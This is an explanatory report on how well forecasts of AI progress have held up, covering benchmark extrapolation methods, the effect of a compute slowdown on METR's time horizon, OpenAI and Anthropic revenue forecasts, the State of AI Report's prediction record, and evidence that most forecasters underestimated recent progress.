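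A high index score is also weak evidence that a model can replace an employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the index and four others on work from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. An investor who wants to know which jobs AI can do would therefore need evidence about those jobs as well as the index.

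### From release date or compute to a benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared direct forecasts of benchmark scores with forecasts that go through a measure of general ability. Their one-step method fits an S-shaped curve from training compute or release date straight to the score. Their two-step method works as follows:

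1. Fit a straight line that relates the general ability of the leading models to their release date or compute.
2. Extend the line to the date or amount of compute in question.
3. Convert the predicted ability into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve, fitted to all the available models.

They tried two measures of general ability. One was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, which rises when users prefer its answers to another model's. The other was PC-1, the single combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models.

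To test the methods, they sorted 38 models by date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the leading models in the next one. The typical errors (root mean square), in percentage points, were:

| Measure of general ability | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

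Adding a step that first predicted general ability reduced the error of forecasts based on release date by a quarter to a third. For forecasts based on compute, the extra step helped only when PC-1 was the measure of ability, and made the forecast much worse with Elo. Release date probably did well because newer models have better algorithms as well as more compute. It is also public, unlike most models' compute.

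In a separate test, Pimpale and colleagues used each model's actual PC-1 score, so only the last step could add error. The typical error was still 6.8 points. This test covered all the models, while the other covered only the leaders, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that over short periods, much of the error comes from differences between benchmarks that even a perfect forecast of general ability wouldn't remove. Some of the test periods were only two months long, too short for a wrong growth rate to add much error.

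They made their real forecast in February 2025, using release date and Elo. They predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would score 87 percent on SWE-Bench Verified and 66 percent on Cybench. The actual scores at the end of 2025 were 80.9 and 82 percent. The median forecasts in the AI Digest survey of 421 people were 88 and 62 percent, so the survey's errors were nearly the same as those from fitting a line and a curve.

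On RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues predicted 0.73, far below the outcome of 1.13 and the survey's forecast of 1.1. They had scores from only eight models, and METR had made little effort to get the best performance out of each one. That effort makes a large difference to scores. On SWE-Bench Verified, they forecast 54 percent for agents with a simple set of tools and 87 percent for the best agents. They also warned that their method didn't account for the new reasoning models, which might improve faster.

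### If growth in compute slows down

Starting from the release date assumes that progress continues at its past rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to METR's time horizon if laboratories could no longer increase their compute as quickly. Their argument has three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, *A × C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is the gain from algorithms.
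2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute. As ideas become harder to find, a steady rate of algorithmic progress requires steady growth in experimental compute.
3. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, all three grow at the same rate.

Since both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, it follows in this model that the growth of one is proportional to the growth of the other:

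*future growth of time horizon = future growth of compute × (past growth of time horizon ÷ past growth of compute)*

Growth here means the exponential growth rate. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and slowed to twofold, its growth rate would halve, and a time horizon that had doubled every 7 months would double every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, which slows from about 2028. On that projection, models would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. Completing month-long tasks 80 percent of the time would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

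Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. Within each family, the time horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory requires, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider this evidence decisive because it covers only two families.

Nobody can test the main forecast yet because the slowdown it predicts is still in the future. But the past year doesn't fit the theory very well. If the time horizon doubled every seven months from 4 hours 49 minutes, it would reach about 16 hours at the end of 2026, yet Cotra already considered 24 hours too low in March. For the theory to explain this, research compute would have had to grow faster than before. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues use, OpenAI's research compute had grown about 3.3-fold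 a year, nearly the same rate as the time horizon. The expected rise in its research spending in 2025 would have bought only about 2.3 times as much compute.

One year is weak evidence, and compute may take months to affect new models. But the theory also leaves out AI systems that do research themselves. It treats experimental compute as the only limit on better algorithms, so extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. If AI can speed up research without much more compute, a slowdown in spending would cause a shorter delay than the forecast suggests.

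### Extending revenue growth

In 2026, a reader asked the AI Futures Project to forecast OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue for the end of the year. Extending each company's growth trend gave $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI, but the project gave no confident answer. It found it hard to believe that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI by so much with less compute, since Anthropic would have to take chips away from research or earn much higher margins. However, a rough estimate of the market allowed for enormous growth, since advertising alone could perhaps bring OpenAI $100 billion a year.

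Anthropic did overtake OpenAI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $65 billion by the end of July, when OpenAI's was around $40 billion. A filing with the US securities regulator put Anthropic's at about $81 billion on 31 October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Parekh puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion in late November. Anthropic also rented much more compute during the year, including SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, which probably eased the shortage that had made the trend seem implausible.

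Several simple rules and published forecasts can be compared with these figures, in billions of dollars:

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company repeats its 2025 growth | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| The AI Futures Project's trend lines | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| The two together repeat their 2025 growth | – | – | 141 |
| Superforecasters | – | – | 90 |
| Latest figures | 70 | 81 | 151 |

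The first row uses 3.8-fold growth for OpenAI and tenfold for Anthropic, and the third uses 4.7-fold for both together. Forecasting the companies separately gives a higher total because the faster-growing one makes up a larger share of the total each year. If Anthropic continues at its pace from July to October, it will reach about $94 billion by the end of December, and the total will probably be closer to the sum of the separate extrapolations than to the combined one.

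The errors in the AI Futures Project's trend lines also partly cancel out. OpenAI is already $10 billion above its line, while Anthropic will probably finish slightly below its own. A forecaster interested only in total demand for AI could have extended the trends without deciding which company would win.

The project's doubts were still reasonable. No company can grow tenfold a year for long, and a trend line doesn't show when that growth will stop. Anthropic warns in its own filing that its growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). If Anthropic grew tenfold again in 2027, its annualized revenue would be more than $900 billion, comparable to total world spending on AI infrastructure this year.

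### Predictions of single events

Benchmark scores and revenue follow measurable trends. By contrast, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes around ten predictions each year about specific events in the next 12 months, such as an acquisition or a model crossing some threshold. Of the 69 predictions it has graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent if a partly right prediction counts as half a hit.

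The rate means little by itself, because many of the events were unlikely and the grades are the report's own. Getting half the predictions right would be excellent if the events were all unlikely, but dreadful if they were all nearly certain. Without a probability for each prediction, readers can't tell how surprising the correct ones were.

In an analysis of the report's predictions up to 2024, those about companies' products and behaviour scored 75 percent, with partial hits counted as half. Predictions about hardware scored 44 percent and those about investment 38 percent, but there were only eight hardware predictions and four investment predictions. Many of the missed predictions had the right direction but the wrong date. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. Nobody did in time, but according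 to the report it has happened since.

Questions with several conditions are even harder to learn from. In the 2022 tournament that included questions on Cotra's inputs, forecasters estimated when a single system would pass four tests: a two-hour Turing test, questions in many fields, interview-level programming problems, and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, according to Hadshar (2023), *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. A system that passes only three of the tests doesn't count, so the answer depends on whichever test takes longest. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (September 2025) judged that the tournament's forecasters had all been wrong about AI.

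The superforecasters' answers also depended on how the organisers asked the question. About 26 percent of them gave at least even odds of artificial general intelligence by 2070, but about 38 percent agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072, a difference that the two extra years are unlikely to explain.

### A shared mistake about the pace

In the AI Digest survey, some benchmark forecasts were too high and others too low. Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public and company leaders with the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

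Todd's own forecasts were higher than most, and several were still far too low:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% reliability | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

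Even AI 2027, which overestimated the size of the largest training runs by a factor of several, underestimated revenue. It predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Most forecasts of AI progress in mathematics were too late by decades. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

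Not every forecast was too low. Todd forecast that the leading laboratories' revenue would be $225 billion at the end of 2026, which now looks too high. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also thought in percentage points, even though an improvement from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is about as large as one from 10 to 20 percent. The two steps are also about equal on the S-shaped curve, because both roughly double the odds that a model solves a given problem. A forecaster who expects a fixed number of points each year will therefore guess much too low while scores are climbing from near zero.

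Item-by-item forecasting didn't cause the first error, but it contributed to the second, since someone who looks at one benchmark at a time can easily mistake a low score for slow progress. If Cotra had expected the index to rise only half as fast as before, she would have forecast about 162 for the end of 2026 and 67 percent on FrontierMath, and her figures for the other benchmarks would also have been too low. An index makes such an assumption easier to notice because the forecaster has to choose one growth rate and state it. With separate questions, the same cautious guess can affect every answer without being stated.
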